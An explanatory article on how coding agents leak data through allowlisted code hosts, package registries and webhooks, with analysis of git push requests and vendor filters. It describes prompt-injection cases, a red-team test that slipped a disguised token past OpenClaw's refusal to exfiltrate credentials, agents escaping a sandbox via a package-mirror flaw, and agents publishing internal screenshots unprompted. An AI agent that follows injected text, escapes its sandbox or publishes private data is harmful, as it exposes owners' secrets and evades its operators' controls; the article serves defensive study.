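# Data leaks by coding agents through git push, package managers and webhooks

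## Coding agents, network allowlists and data leaks

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls services to complete a software task. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding agents usually work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses they can use. Network access is usually limited to a list of approved hosts. This list nearly always includes code hosts such as GitHub and GitLab, which store repositories for many unrelated customers, and package registries, the public collections from which developers download ready-made code. Anyone with an account can upload to either, so an agent can send source code, passwords or customer records out of the sandbox over a connection that the company approved in advance.

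Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving data to a place its owner did not permit. The term covers both theft and accidental publication by an agent, since the owner loses the same data either way.

### How an agent works on a repository

Most software teams keep their code in git, a program that records every saved change to a set of files. The files and their history together are called a repository. An agent begins by cloning the repository, which copies the files and normally their whole history onto the machine where it will work. In the cloud version of Claude Code, for example, every session starts on a new virtual machine with a fresh clone, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. An agent with the full history can leak a password that somebody deleted from the files years ago, because the old versions still contain it.

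The agent then reads and edits the code and installs packages, which contain other people's code that the project depends on. It runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Once they pass, it makes a commit, a saved snapshot of the changes with a short message. The commit goes on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged.

Before pushing, the agent may have sent out only requests for packages. A push sends the new commits to the copy of the repository on the code host. The agent then opens a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to review the branch and merge it into the main version. Either step can start a build job, which is code that the host runs automatically on a server after a repository event. Many agents also read and answer issues, the discussion threads in which people report bugs.

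A repository write is any action that adds data to a code host: a push, pull request, issue, comment, release or new repository. Nearly all of these need a token, a credential that lets a program act under an account's permissions. An agent on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's own token, so it can write wherever the developer can, including to repositories unrelated to the task.

### Why agents run behind a network filter

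Egress filtering controls which connections can leave a sandbox or company network. For agents, it usually uses an allowlist. The operator names the permitted destinations, and the filter blocks everything else.

Makers of coding agents adopted network allowlists largely because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, traced the problem to how language models take in text. The user's request, a web page and a stranger's bug report all reach the model as one sequence, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison named three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with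 the outside. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. One of his examples was a GitHub connector that had all three. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that carried the private data out.

A coding agent almost always has access to both private data and untrusted content, because it needs the repository and reads issues and package documentation full of text by strangers. The outward channel is the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent useless. Willison observed that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the exploits he had collected, usually by closing that channel. He had little faith in products that try to recognise malicious text, because catching 95% of attacks is still a failure by the standards of web security.

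At launch in May 2025, each Codex agent ran in a cloud container with no internet access, preloaded with the user's code and dependencies, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). OpenAI later made internet access optional, but it is still off by default, both in the cloud and on a developer's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Anthropic turned to network limits for a different reason. Claude Code had asked users to approve most commands, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) conceded that constant approval makes people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. It argues that both limits are necessary, because without network isolation a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file isolation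 it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

OpenAI now routinely restricts which domains Codex can reach when its own staff use it. The policy it describes allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026).

### What the preset allowlists contain

Few users write their own allowlist, so the vendors' presets largely determine what many agents can reach. Codex users who switch on internet access can choose an empty list, no restriction, or a preset called "Common dependencies". The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in that preset. They include the code hosts github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, and the main package registries, including npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, crates.io for Rust, RubyGems and NuGet. Some entries, such as google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com,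 are much broader than a registry.

A separate Codex setting allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to fetch data, and blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which they normally use to send or change it. OpenAI leaves network access off by default and provides a domain list for people who turn it on, an approach Willison thought sensible.

GitHub's Copilot agent has a firewall that is on by default. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. A "recommended allowlist", also on by default, lets the agent download dependencies from package registries for twelve programming languages, operating-system package repositories and container registries, which hold ready-made software environments. The full list in GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, includes npm, PyPI, RubyGems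 and crates.io, but not gitlab.com or bitbucket.org. Copilot's default list is therefore narrower than OpenAI's for code hosts and about as broad for registries. GitHub gives data exfiltration as a reason for the firewall, but warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it and that it is not a comprehensive solution.

Other products follow the same pattern. Claude Code's cloud sessions use a "Trusted" list by default, which includes GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and the common registries, although a separate proxy with tighter rules handles GitHub operations. The list also has a wildcard entry for amazonaws.com, a domain under which Amazon's cloud customers rent storage and servers. Even the lowest access level in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, lets the agent clone repositories from GitHub and GitLab and open pull requests, according to Kiro's *Internet Access*.

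The allowlist presets include code hosts and package registries because coding agents need them. Anthropic says in its network requirements for Claude Science, another product that runs model-written code, that cloning, fetching and pushing fail if a company's firewall blocks the GitHub domains. An agent also cannot install a missing package if it cannot reach the registry. An operator can shorten the presets, for example by removing Bitbucket if the team uses only GitHub, but removing the code host that the team does use would stop much of the agent's work.

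### A host name does not identify the recipient

An allowlist specifies only hosts, but whether a transfer is a leak depends on which account the agent writes under, which repository receives the data, and who can read that repository. For example, an allowlist that permits github.com so that an agent can push to a company's private repository also permits a push to a public repository in somebody's personal account.

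In OpenAI's own illustration of prompt injection, a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue that contains a disguised instruction, and the agent sends its latest commit message to a server that the attacker controls. That server's domain is not in the "Common dependencies" preset, so an agent limited to the preset could not have reached it. But if the instruction had asked for the same text in a comment on a public GitHub issue, and the agent had a token that could post there, the domain list would have let it through. The configuration that OpenAI published from its internal use of Codex has the same limit. It blocks pastebin.com, a site where people post text for others to read, but a public repository on a permitted code host serves that purpose equally well.

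The built-in proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox allows or blocks traffic based on the requested host name, and Anthropic states in its documentation that the proxy does not decrypt or inspect the traffic. Anthropic also warns users that allowing broad domains like github.com may allow data exfiltration. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". The claim can be true only if the allowlist contains no destination where an attacker could collect the data, and the usual presets include such destinations.

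Some filters can restrict access by path as well as by host. GitHub lets administrators add a full web address to Copilot's allowlist, and the firewall then allows only that path and the paths below it. On a server that gives each project its own path, such a rule can allow access to one project without allowing access to the others. The rule does not control which account writes to the project or who can read the result, and it does not restrict access to the GitHub hosts that the firewall always allows.

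The weakness is older than coding agents. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has a sub-entry on exfiltration to code repositories (T1567.001), created on 9 March 2020 and last modified on 24 October 2025. A popular code host gives an attacker cover when machines on the network already use it, according to the sub-entry. The parent entry, *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), adds that firewall rules may already permit the traffic.

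A companion sub-entry, *Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration Over Webhook* (T1567.004), was created on 20 July 2023 and last changed on 15 April 2025. A webhook is a web address that accepts automated messages, or a setting that makes a service send them. Slack and Discord let users create such addresses. An attacker can post stolen data directly to one, or set up a victim's service to send new data there repeatedly.

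MITRE's countermeasures fit coding agents poorly. Against leaks to code repositories, it suggests a web proxy that blocks unauthorised services, but this doesn't prevent leaks through services the company has authorised. Against leaks through webhooks, it suggests software that inspects uploads from web browsers, but coding agents mostly work from the command line. The warning signs it lists for code repositories include uploads straight after heavy file reading and unusual pushes outside working hours, but a coding agent may do both as part of its normal work.

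### Three causes of a leak

Both ATT&CK entries assume an adversary, but leaks by coding agents have three distinct causes, one of which involves no adversary. A defence against one cause can be useless against another.

In a prompt injection attack, text from an attacker steers the model, and the agent sends the data with its own tools and token. The code host therefore records an ordinary write from a legitimate account. The attack requires all three parts of Willison's combination, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents the theft.

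**A malicious package** can leak data without the model's cooperation. When the agent installs a package or runs the project's tests, the package's code may run too, and it can use whatever the sandbox contains. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that code written by an agent can likewise reach the files, credentials and network of its environment. Training the model to better resist injected instructions does not help, because the model never has to read or follow any.

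The timing of network limits also matters more for packages than for injected text. In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts run with full internet access and can use the user's configured secrets, which Codex removes before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from a model that might follow an injected instruction, but not from a malicious package that the setup script installs. Copilot's firewall has a comparable gap because GitHub does not apply it to processes that start in the configured setup steps.

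**Unprompted publication.** An agent may publish data without being told to by its user or an attacker, because publishing helps it finish the task. In *PixelLeak*, the security company Glow reported in September 2026 that agents had put internal screenshots on public GitHub pages while preparing changes for review. These leaks required private data and an outward channel, but not untrusted content, the other element of Willison's combination. Software that scans incoming text for malicious instructions would not have caught these leaks, because no such instructions were involved, and a domain list that admits GitHub would have let the images through. To prevent such leaks, an operator has to control which repositories the agent can write to and who can read them.

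## What a network filter can see of a git push

To stop a leak through an approved code host, a filter has to identify which repository will receive the data. Git sends this information with every push, but in the encrypted part of the connection. The filter's options therefore depend on how much of the connection it can read.

### The requests in a push

Git usually sends a push over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, or over SSH, a protocol for encrypted sessions with another machine. Over HTTPS, git uses ordinary web requests. Each request has a method, such as GET or POST, a path that identifies something on the server, and headers that carry details such as login credentials. A POST request also has a body, which holds the data being sent.

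Git's protocol documentation sets out the sequence for a push:

1. The client, which is the git program on the agent's machine, sends a GET request for the repository's references. A reference is a name, such as a branch or tag, that points to a commit. The request consists of the repository's path, the ending `info/refs`, and the name of the service that the client wants to use, `git-receive-pack`.
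2. The server returns its references, the identifier of the commit that each one points to, and the protocol features that it supports. The client can then work out which commits the server lacks.
3. The client sends a POST request to `git-receive-pack` under the same repository path. The body begins with the reference updates, which tell the server what to change. Each update contains the old commit identifier, the new one, and the name of the branch or tag. A row of zeros in place of the old identifier creates a new reference, and zeros in place of the new identifier delete one.
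4. The rest of the body is the packfile, a compressed bundle of the commits and file contents that the server needs.

For a repository named `app` owned by the account `company`, both paths begin with `/company/app.git/`, so the path identifies the repository. The login header identifies the account pushing to it, and the body contains the branch name and the data. The push doesn't show whether the repository is public, because that is a setting on the code host.

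The size of the packfile depends on what the destination already has. If the company's own repository has everything except the agent's latest commit, the client sends little more than that commit. A new, empty repository has no references to report, so the client sends the whole history of the branch. An agent that pushes to a new public repository by mistake can therefore publish years of old file versions along with its own change.

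### A fetch uses almost the same requests

Git uses a service called `git-upload-pack` for both a clone and a fetch, which downloads only new commits. The services are named for what the server does. It uploads a packfile to the client in a fetch and receives one in a push.

A fetch also starts with a GET request to `info/refs`. The client then sends a POST request that lists the commits it is requesting and some that it already has, and the server replies with a packfile. The data moves in the opposite direction from a push, but the HTTP methods are the same.

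*Git Wire Protocol v2* (Chacon, 2026) traces a clone of a small repository under the current version of the protocol, git's default since October 2020. The client first sends a GET request to learn what the server can do, then one POST request for the references and another for the packfile. The older version needs one GET and one POST. A filter that sees only HTTP methods would have trouble distinguishing either clone from a push.

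The amount of data uploaded is a better clue, and a filter can measure it without decrypting anything. In Chacon's example, the client sent only 456 bytes in its request bodies, so a large upload to github.com is probably a push. But a small push can upload no more data than a fetch. According to Git's documentation, a client that is fetching may list 256 commits it already has before it stops looking for shared history. At 50 bytes per line, that is about 12.8 kilobytes, while a push that contains a single stolen API key can be much smaller. Upload size can therefore reveal the theft of a large codebase, but it is of little use for detecting a stolen key.

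### SSH conceals the repository and the operation

As Chacon notes, git runs the same two server programs over SSH. The client specifies the program and the repository only after the encrypted session has begun. A filter outside the session sees the server's IP address, the port, and the timing and amount of traffic. It cannot distinguish one repository from another, or reliably distinguish a push from a fetch.

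A proxy that decrypts web traffic cannot read a git push over SSH, because SSH is a separate protocol with its own encryption. According to Docker's *Policies*, an operator can allow SSH from Docker's sandboxes for coding agents only by adding a rule for the destination's IP address and port. Such a rule for GitHub would allow SSH access to every repository that GitHub serves from that address, limited only by the agent's credentials.

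An operator who wants to control pushes by repository therefore has to block SSH to the code host and have git use HTTPS instead. This should cause little disruption on GitHub, which supports both protocols for the same repositories.

### Three pushes to github.com

Suppose an agent pushes the same branch over HTTPS to three repositories on github.com: the company's private repository, a stranger's repository, and a public repository that the company owns, perhaps for its documentation. The first push is the agent's job, but the other two leak the company's code.

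| What the filter reads | What it finds | Which pushes it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | An address that GitHub uses for many repositories | None |
| Host name | github.com in every push | None |
| HTTP method | GET and then POST in every push | None |
| Decrypted URL path | The account and repository name | All three, but the operator must supply a list of which repositories are private |
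| Decrypted body | Branch names, commit identifiers and files | None by destination, because the body does not contain the repository's name |

A filter can usually learn the host name without decryption. A client that uses a proxy first asks it to open a connection to github.com, then encrypts everything it sends through that connection. To read the method, path or body of individual GET and POST requests, the proxy needs TLS interception, which means decrypting the traffic, examining it, and encrypting it again before passing it on. This works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, and some reject it because they accept only a certificate specified in advance.

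Reading the path makes the largest difference. Git's documentation points out that server administrators can set permissions by directory because each repository has its own path, and a proxy can use the same property from the client's side. If the operator permits everything under the company's account name, the proxy blocks the push to the stranger's repository but allows the push to the company's public repository. This gap is serious for accidental publication, because an agent may well choose one of the company's own repositories. The operator can close the gap by permitting only listed repositories, as long as somebody updates the list when a private repository becomes public.

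OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the documentation for the proxy that Codex uses on a developer's own machine, includes an example of a path rule for api.github.com that accepts only POST and PUT requests whose path begins with `/repos/openai/`. The proxy rejects any other request to that host. The rule would stop an agent from commenting on an issue in someone else's repository through that host, but it would not distinguish OpenAI's public repositories from its private ones. It also would not control pushes, which go to github.com, so an operator needs rules for both hosts.

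The documented version of the Codex proxy can match a request's method, path, query text and headers, but not its body. It can therefore restrict pushes to one repository but not to one branch, because the branch is named in the reference updates at the start of the body. A repository-aware proxy, which decides by repository, branch and operation, must also read those updates.

The request body is the only part of the push that contains the leaked files. A scanner has to unpack the packfile before it can search the files for passwords, and even a perfect scan would not show which repository the files were going to. The company's private repository is supposed to receive its source code, so a filter needs the URL path, which names the repository, as well as the content to recognise a leak.

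### Rules that allow only downloads

Codex offers a simpler restriction, a setting that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. This permits the first request of a push but blocks the POST request that contains the data, so no push over HTTPS can succeed, regardless of who owns the repository.

The rule also stops ordinary clones and fetches from GitHub, because the client has to send a POST request before it receives any code. Git's older "dumb" protocol uses only GET requests to download a repository's files, but GitHub stopped supporting it on 12 June 2011, according to GitHub's *Git Dumb HTTP Transport to be turned off in 90 days* (2011).

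Losing the ability to clone repositories matters less in Codex's cloud version than it might elsewhere, because OpenAI runs the setup scripts before the restriction applies. An operator can fetch the necessary repositories during setup and allow only downloads afterwards. The agent will have trouble if it later needs another repository, or a package that the package manager fetches through git, but it can still download packages and individual files that servers offer through GET.

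A method rule also requires decrypting any encrypted connection it applies to. The Codex proxy for local use has a "limited" mode that allows the same three methods. According to OpenAI, the proxy blocks HTTPS connections in this mode unless the operator has turned on TLS interception. This is the safe choice, because without decryption the proxy could not distinguish downloads from uploads. Limited mode also blocks SOCKS5, a relay protocol that the proxy otherwise supports and that can carry connections other than web requests.

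OpenAI describes limited mode as intended for read-only network access, but a download request still sends data to the server. The path identifies the requested item, and the query string and headers can contain further information. A short secret fits in any of these. The HTTP method indicates a request's purpose only by convention, so a program can include private data in a GET request as well as in a POST.

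Whether anyone can collect that data depends on the host. GitHub keeps its own server logs, so a stranger could not simply read the addresses an agent requested from github.com. But a customer who runs a server under a shared cloud domain can record every request that reaches it. The wildcard for amazonaws.com in Claude Code's default list covers many such customers, and allowing only GET requests to that domain would not prevent this kind of leak.

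In OpenAI's example, a disguised instruction in a GitHub issue leads to a POST request, which the method rule would block. The same message in a GET request would pass if the attacker's server were on the allowlist. Allowing only downloads therefore protects well against pushes and other large uploads, but it cannot replace a narrow list of allowed hosts.

### Rules that tie hosts to programs

An allowlist can also limit which programs may connect to each host. For example, a policy might let git reach github.com but block all other programs from doing so. A malicious script that tried to contact GitHub directly would then fail.

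If Codex gives its proxy the command that led to a request, the proxy can allow a host outside the allowlist because the user has already approved that command. It still cannot allow a host that the operator has expressly blocked. This rule uses the program's identity to allow more than the allowlist does, whereas a strict per-program policy uses it to remove access that a plain host rule would give.

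NVIDIA's OpenShell uses the strict form, in which each domain in a policy has its own list of permitted programs. OpenShell enforces file and network restrictions in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that can write code and work with files. The default policy allowed git and gh, GitHub's command-line program, to reach github.com and api.github.com.

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes a test of these restrictions by the security company Lasso, published in April 2026. In the first of two attacks, a user asked OpenClaw to create a cryptocurrency price tracker based on a GitHub repository. The repository was malicious and contained instructions for the user or agent to install the project's packages. When OpenClaw installed them, a script used git and gh to open a pull request on the attacker's repository. The pull request contained OpenClaw's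 configuration file, which included the user's OpenClaw credentials and API keys.

OpenShell allowed the transfer because the policy permitted git and gh to connect to GitHub. The policy did not account for an untrusted script starting those programs, or for the pull request going to a stranger's repository. Pearl reported that the script could have taken any other file the OpenClaw process could read.

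Pearl gave the script a GitHub token from the attacker's account instead of using the victim's, so that the attack would work even if the victim had never connected the agent to GitHub. An operator can protect the repositories that the victim's account can reach by giving the agent a token with narrow permissions, but this does not prevent a program in the sandbox from writing to GitHub from another account.

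Two other safeguards initially worked. GitHub found the attacker's token in the malicious repository and revoked it, and OpenClaw refused to run the script because it recognised the token. Pearl then disguised the token, and the script ran. OpenClaw identified the script as malicious only after the credentials had left.

The second attack used a malicious npm package. Its installation script set itself up to run repeatedly and sent the last 30 lines of the sandbox's command history to a Discord server. The policy permitted this because it allowed Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to reach Discord. Permission for Node.js is particularly broad because it covers almost any JavaScript the agent installs. The script also changed a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw reads in later sessions.

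Pearl made four changes to the installation before the tests:

- Pearl added OpenAI's API to the allowlist so that OpenClaw could reach its language model.
- The default policy for Discord did not permit any program to use it, so Pearl added Node.js.
- Pearl also added Node.js to the policy for the npm registry, because the policy had the wrong location for the program.
- The policy allowed gh, but the sandbox did not include it, so Pearl installed it.

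Pearl said NVIDIA had already fixed three of these problems in later versions and had an open ticket for the fourth. Pearl's changes weaken the Discord result as evidence about the original defaults, because the connection did not work until Pearl added Node.js. They matter less for the GitHub result, because the default policy already permitted gh and a developer would have good reason to install it. Git was also available without any change and can push files to a repository without gh.

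NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its vulnerability disclosure programme. It said that NemoClaw used OpenShell for exactly this kind of scenario and provided sandboxes "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl disagreed, because the sandbox had not prevented the loss of the credentials.

Pearl acknowledged that OpenShell had enforced its policy correctly. The sandbox also protected the rest of the machine. In *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, bdtechtalks reported Pearl's warning that without it an attacker could have reached the host's files and network. But this doesn't help a user whose valuable credentials were inside the sandbox, because the default policy gave a malicious script an easy way to get them out.

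Pearl concluded that a static allowlist is insufficient because it cannot determine what an agent is trying to do. In the GitHub attack, the user had a reason to read from the stranger's repository but not to write to it, so a proxy that checked the destination of each write could have blocked the pull request without determining anyone's intent.

The test is a demonstration on an early alpha release, and Pearl did not report how often the attacks succeeded. Lasso sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that sandboxes are not enough. Still, the central result follows from the policy, because a rule that permits git to reach github.com cannot reject a push to the wrong repository.

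### Limits that vendors acknowledge

Several vendors warn that their filters cannot prevent leaks through approved hosts. Docker's *Network policies*, which describes an older, experimental version of its agent sandboxes, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to any content there, including other users' content, and that agents could use such domains to exfiltrate data. In the newer documentation, the warning still covers user content but no longer mentions exfiltration. The documentation also tells operators to allow only domains they trust with their data.

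A filter can decrypt traffic without inspecting its content. By default, the older version of Docker's filter decrypts HTTPS traffic, which lets the proxy enforce its host rules more reliably and add login credentials for certain services. But Docker says the filter does not inspect the content of that traffic. An operator who knows that a product intercepts TLS therefore still needs to find out which parts of each request the product uses in its decisions.

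Some programs do not work when Docker's proxy decrypts their traffic, so an operator can exempt the hosts they use. For those hosts, the proxy passes the encrypted connection through and checks only the host and port. Docker warns that exempting github.com prevents the proxy from inspecting what the agent does there.

Some of Docker's examples are not fully consistent with its warnings. Under the heading "Restrict to package managers only", the older documentation recommends a policy for strict control that allows github.com, which accepts uploads as well as downloads.

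The newer version lets users choose between allowing all traffic, blocking all traffic, and a "Balanced" policy that permits common development services, including code hosts, package managers and cloud services. Docker cautions that the default domains include broad wildcards, such as one for googleapis.com that covers many services besides AI, and advises users to remove the entries they do not need.

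A filter can also miss traffic that it was never set up to check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50674 · Docker · Docker Sandboxes* (2026) describes a flaw where Docker's allowlist did not apply to DNS lookups, which translate host names into IP addresses, so a program could leak data through them.

According to GitHub, the Copilot firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs commands. It does not cover the configured setup steps or Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, the programs that connect an agent to outside tools and services. If an MCP server can post to a code host or a chat service, the agent can send data through it without the firewall filtering the request. Removing that service from the allowlist would not block these requests, so the operator would have to remove the MCP server or limit what it can do.

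When the Copilot firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps a reviewer notice a failed attempt to contact an unknown server, but a leak through a permitted host produces no warning.

GitHub also lets repository administrators turn off the firewall and add their own allowed destinations, unless the organisation's owners prohibit it. A company that relies on one network policy for all its repositories has to change these defaults. Otherwise, an administrator who adds a host to fix a failed build can give the agent a new place to send data.

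GitLab's agent sandbox has a recommended allowlist of package registries and development sites, which is off by default. The list includes github.com, and GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that the listed destinations could be used to exfiltrate data. But an example configuration on the same page leaves the list off and permits gitlab.com and all its subdomains. This setup blocks other code hosts but still lets the agent reach the one it uses for its own work.

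The GitLab documentation also says that if the sandbox program is present but lacks the privileges to create a sandbox, GitLab displays a warning and runs the command without one, which removes the protection entirely. An operator who has checked only the list of permitted domains could miss this. The limited mode in Codex's proxy is safer in this respect because it blocks encrypted connections that it cannot inspect.

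When Codex runs locally, network access and the network proxy are separate settings, and both are off by default. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, the agent's commands have unrestricted access to the internet, because the domain rules take effect only when the proxy is also on.

Even a working filter may leave too little evidence to identify a leak afterwards. Docker's network log lists the host, the number of requests and the time of the latest one. The Codex proxy can record the host, port, method and its own decision, but OpenAI leaves out full addresses and paths to avoid storing sensitive text that may appear in an address. The three pushes to github.com would therefore look much the same in either log, and an investigator would need the code host's records to find out which repository received the data.

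## Package managers, webhooks and build jobs as routes out

A git push is one of several ways data can leave through an approved service. Package managers run other people's code inside the sandbox, chat services accept messages from any program that has the right webhook address, and code hosts run jobs on separate machines after a push. Some of these transfers bypass the sandbox's filter because the data leaves from a machine outside the sandbox.

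### What happens during a package install

A package manager is a program that fetches the outside code a project depends on, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python. A typical install has three stages:

1. The package manager looks up each package by name, and the registry replies with the available versions and the addresses of their files.
2. It downloads and unpacks the version it has chosen, then does the same for any packages that this one needs.
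3. It runs the package's install script, if there is one. Packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling code for the user's machine.

Looking up and downloading packages normally sends out little data. The requests reveal which packages a project uses, and can reveal the names of a company's internal packages if the package manager searches for those in the public registry. By default, npm also sends the registry a list of the project's dependencies to check for known security flaws. Lookup and download requests could carry a short secret, but usually only the registry's operator would see it.

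The install script is a much greater risk, because it can read any file and use any connection available to the agent. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 370 malicious Python packages from a collection of 9,536 that PyPI had removed. They labelled 2,962 signs of malicious behaviour, and 86% were in `setup.py`, a file that pip runs when it installs a package from source. The next most common place was a file that runs when a program first loads the package. The sample contains only packages that had been caught, so undetected malware may look different.

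An operator can reduce this risk by making pip accept only prebuilt packages, which it installs without running `setup.py`. Some packages are not available in that form.

npm ran install scripts automatically for sixteen years. Version 12 became generally available on 8 July 2026 with the scripts off by default, as Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. A dependency's script now runs only if the project explicitly allows it. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the block also covers packages that npm would compile automatically without a written script. Some legitimate packages will therefore fail to build until somebody allows them. An agent trying to fix the build could add that permission itself if it can edit the project's settings, so a reviewer should check any change to the list.

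The new default blocks only the scripts of dependencies, as the blogger Stéphane Robert points out, so a project's own scripts still run. It also doesn't stop malicious code from running later, when the agent runs tests that load the package.

A program with a publishing token can also leak private files by putting them in a package and uploading it to a public registry. npm uses the same host for uploads and downloads, so a host rule that permits installs also permits publishing. PyPI accepts uploads at a separate host, so an operator can block them by leaving that host off the allowlist, as long as no wildcard covers it.

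A rule that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests works better for package registries than for git. Package downloads normally use GET, while uploads to npm and PyPI need other methods, so the rule can block publishing without preventing installs.

### What a private mirror removes and leaves

Many companies run a private registry mirror, a server that downloads packages from the public registries and serves them to machines inside the company. An operator can point the agent's package manager at the mirror and remove the public registries from the allowlist. Programs in the sandbox then can't publish directly to npm or PyPI, even with an attacker's account. The company can also use the mirror as a single place to record requests and hold back new releases.

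However, install scripts still run in the sandbox and can connect to every other host on the allowlist. If the mirror fetches packages on demand, it also forwards the requested package names to the public registry.

A mirror can keep a malicious release after the public registry has removed it. After one of the 2025 npm attacks, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organisations to search their package stores for cached copies (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025). Automated copying can also spread a bad release between registries. The cloud security company Wiz reports in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) that a mirroring service copied a compromised npm package into Maven, the main registry for Java.

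An agent can also attack the mirror itself. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in a security evaluation used a previously unknown flaw in their package mirror, Artifactory, to escape their sandbox and break into Hugging Face's systems. Willison noted that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. GitLab concluded from this that putting a service on an allowlist does not make it trustworthy, as InfoQ reported in *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access*.

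Operators can limit the damage by restricting the mirror's network access to the public registries, since it rarely needs the rest of the internet. An agent that took over such a mirror could still leak data by uploading it to a registry, but it could not contact an arbitrary server.

### The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks

In three attacks in 2025, malicious npm packages stole credentials and placed them in new public GitHub repositories. No coding agent decided to publish the data, but the attacks are relevant to agents because an agent that installs an infected package runs the same script a developer would, and GitHub is on nearly every agent's allowlist.

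The first attack, known as "s1ngularity", affected Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, attackers used a stolen publishing token on 26 August 2025 to release malicious versions, which stayed on npm for four hours. An install script searched each victim's machine for sensitive data and uploaded the results to a public repository through GitHub's command-line program.

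GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, counted 1,346 of these repositories in *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025). It found at least one secret in 1,079 of them and 2,349 distinct secrets in total, about half of which still worked when it checked. GitHub disabled the repositories on the morning of 27 August, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), but GitGuardian thought the attackers had very likely copied everything by then.

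The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 exposed repositories and found 82,901 secrets in their code. A request to change a repository's visibility contains none of its files, which are already on GitHub's servers. A filter that measured uploads or searched them for passwords would therefore have missed this far larger leak.

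The malware also tried to make AI tools on the victims' machines, including Claude and Gemini, search for valuable files and list them. Of the 366 systems where it tried this, only 95 produced the list, and GitGuardian found that some tools had explicitly refused. This didn't prevent the theft, because the malware could find and upload credentials without the tools' help.

The Nx team recognised the releases as fake because they lacked provenance, a signed record of the build that produced a package. But npm installs packages without that record, so the missing provenance did not stop anyone from installing them. A waiting period for new releases would have helped. Since April 2026, pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, has by default installed only releases that are at least 24 hours old, according to Robert. npm has offered a similar delay since February 2026, but it is off by default.

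Shai-Hulud was a worm, malware that spreads by copying itself, that appeared in September 2025. CISA reported that it had compromised over 500 npm packages. It looked for GitHub tokens and cloud service keys, then sent what it found to an address the attacker controlled and to a public repository named "Shai-Hulud". To spread, it logged in to npm as the compromised developer, added its code to that developer's other packages and published them.

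A second version appeared on 24 November. It infected 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Wiz collected over 30,000 repositories of stolen data. There were fewer victims than repositories because a build job could publish the same data each time it ran. The malware's scan listed up to 400,000 unique secrets, but only about 2.5% were verified.

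Wiz traced 99% of the infections to a script that npm ran before installing the package. npm 12's default settings would have blocked those scripts, but attackers could have put the same code elsewhere in the package.

When the second version found no GitHub token on a machine, it used one stolen from an earlier victim. A company's data could then appear under that victim's account, where the company was unlikely to look. Limiting the permissions of the company's own tokens would not have prevented such an upload, because the upload did not use them. It would not have stopped Pearl's test against OpenShell either, since that test used the attacker's token.

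### Webhooks that receive data and webhooks that send it

A Slack or Discord webhook posts the messages it receives to a particular channel. Anyone who has the webhook's URL can send it messages without an account. Development teams use these webhooks for notifications, such as alerts about failed builds.

If a program in the sandbox posts private data to a chat webhook, the request goes through the sandbox filter, which can see the chat service's host name. Operators can block this route by leaving the service off the allowlist. If the agent needs to send notifications, allowing the whole host is too broad, because an attacker's webhook can use the same host. A proxy that decrypts the request can read the URL path, which identifies the webhook, and allow only the team's own.

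Ryan and colleagues labelled 174 instances of exfiltration in the Python malware they studied, of which only six used webhooks. However, CISA advised organisations to block webhook.site, a service that gives anyone an address that records whatever a program sends to it, after the September attack.

A repository webhook makes the code host send a message to an outside address after an event such as a push or a new comment. Companies use webhooks to start deployments and update other tools. A program with the right permissions can create one through the code host's API, the interface programs use to control it. The request to create it contains the outside address and the chosen events, but none of the company's data.

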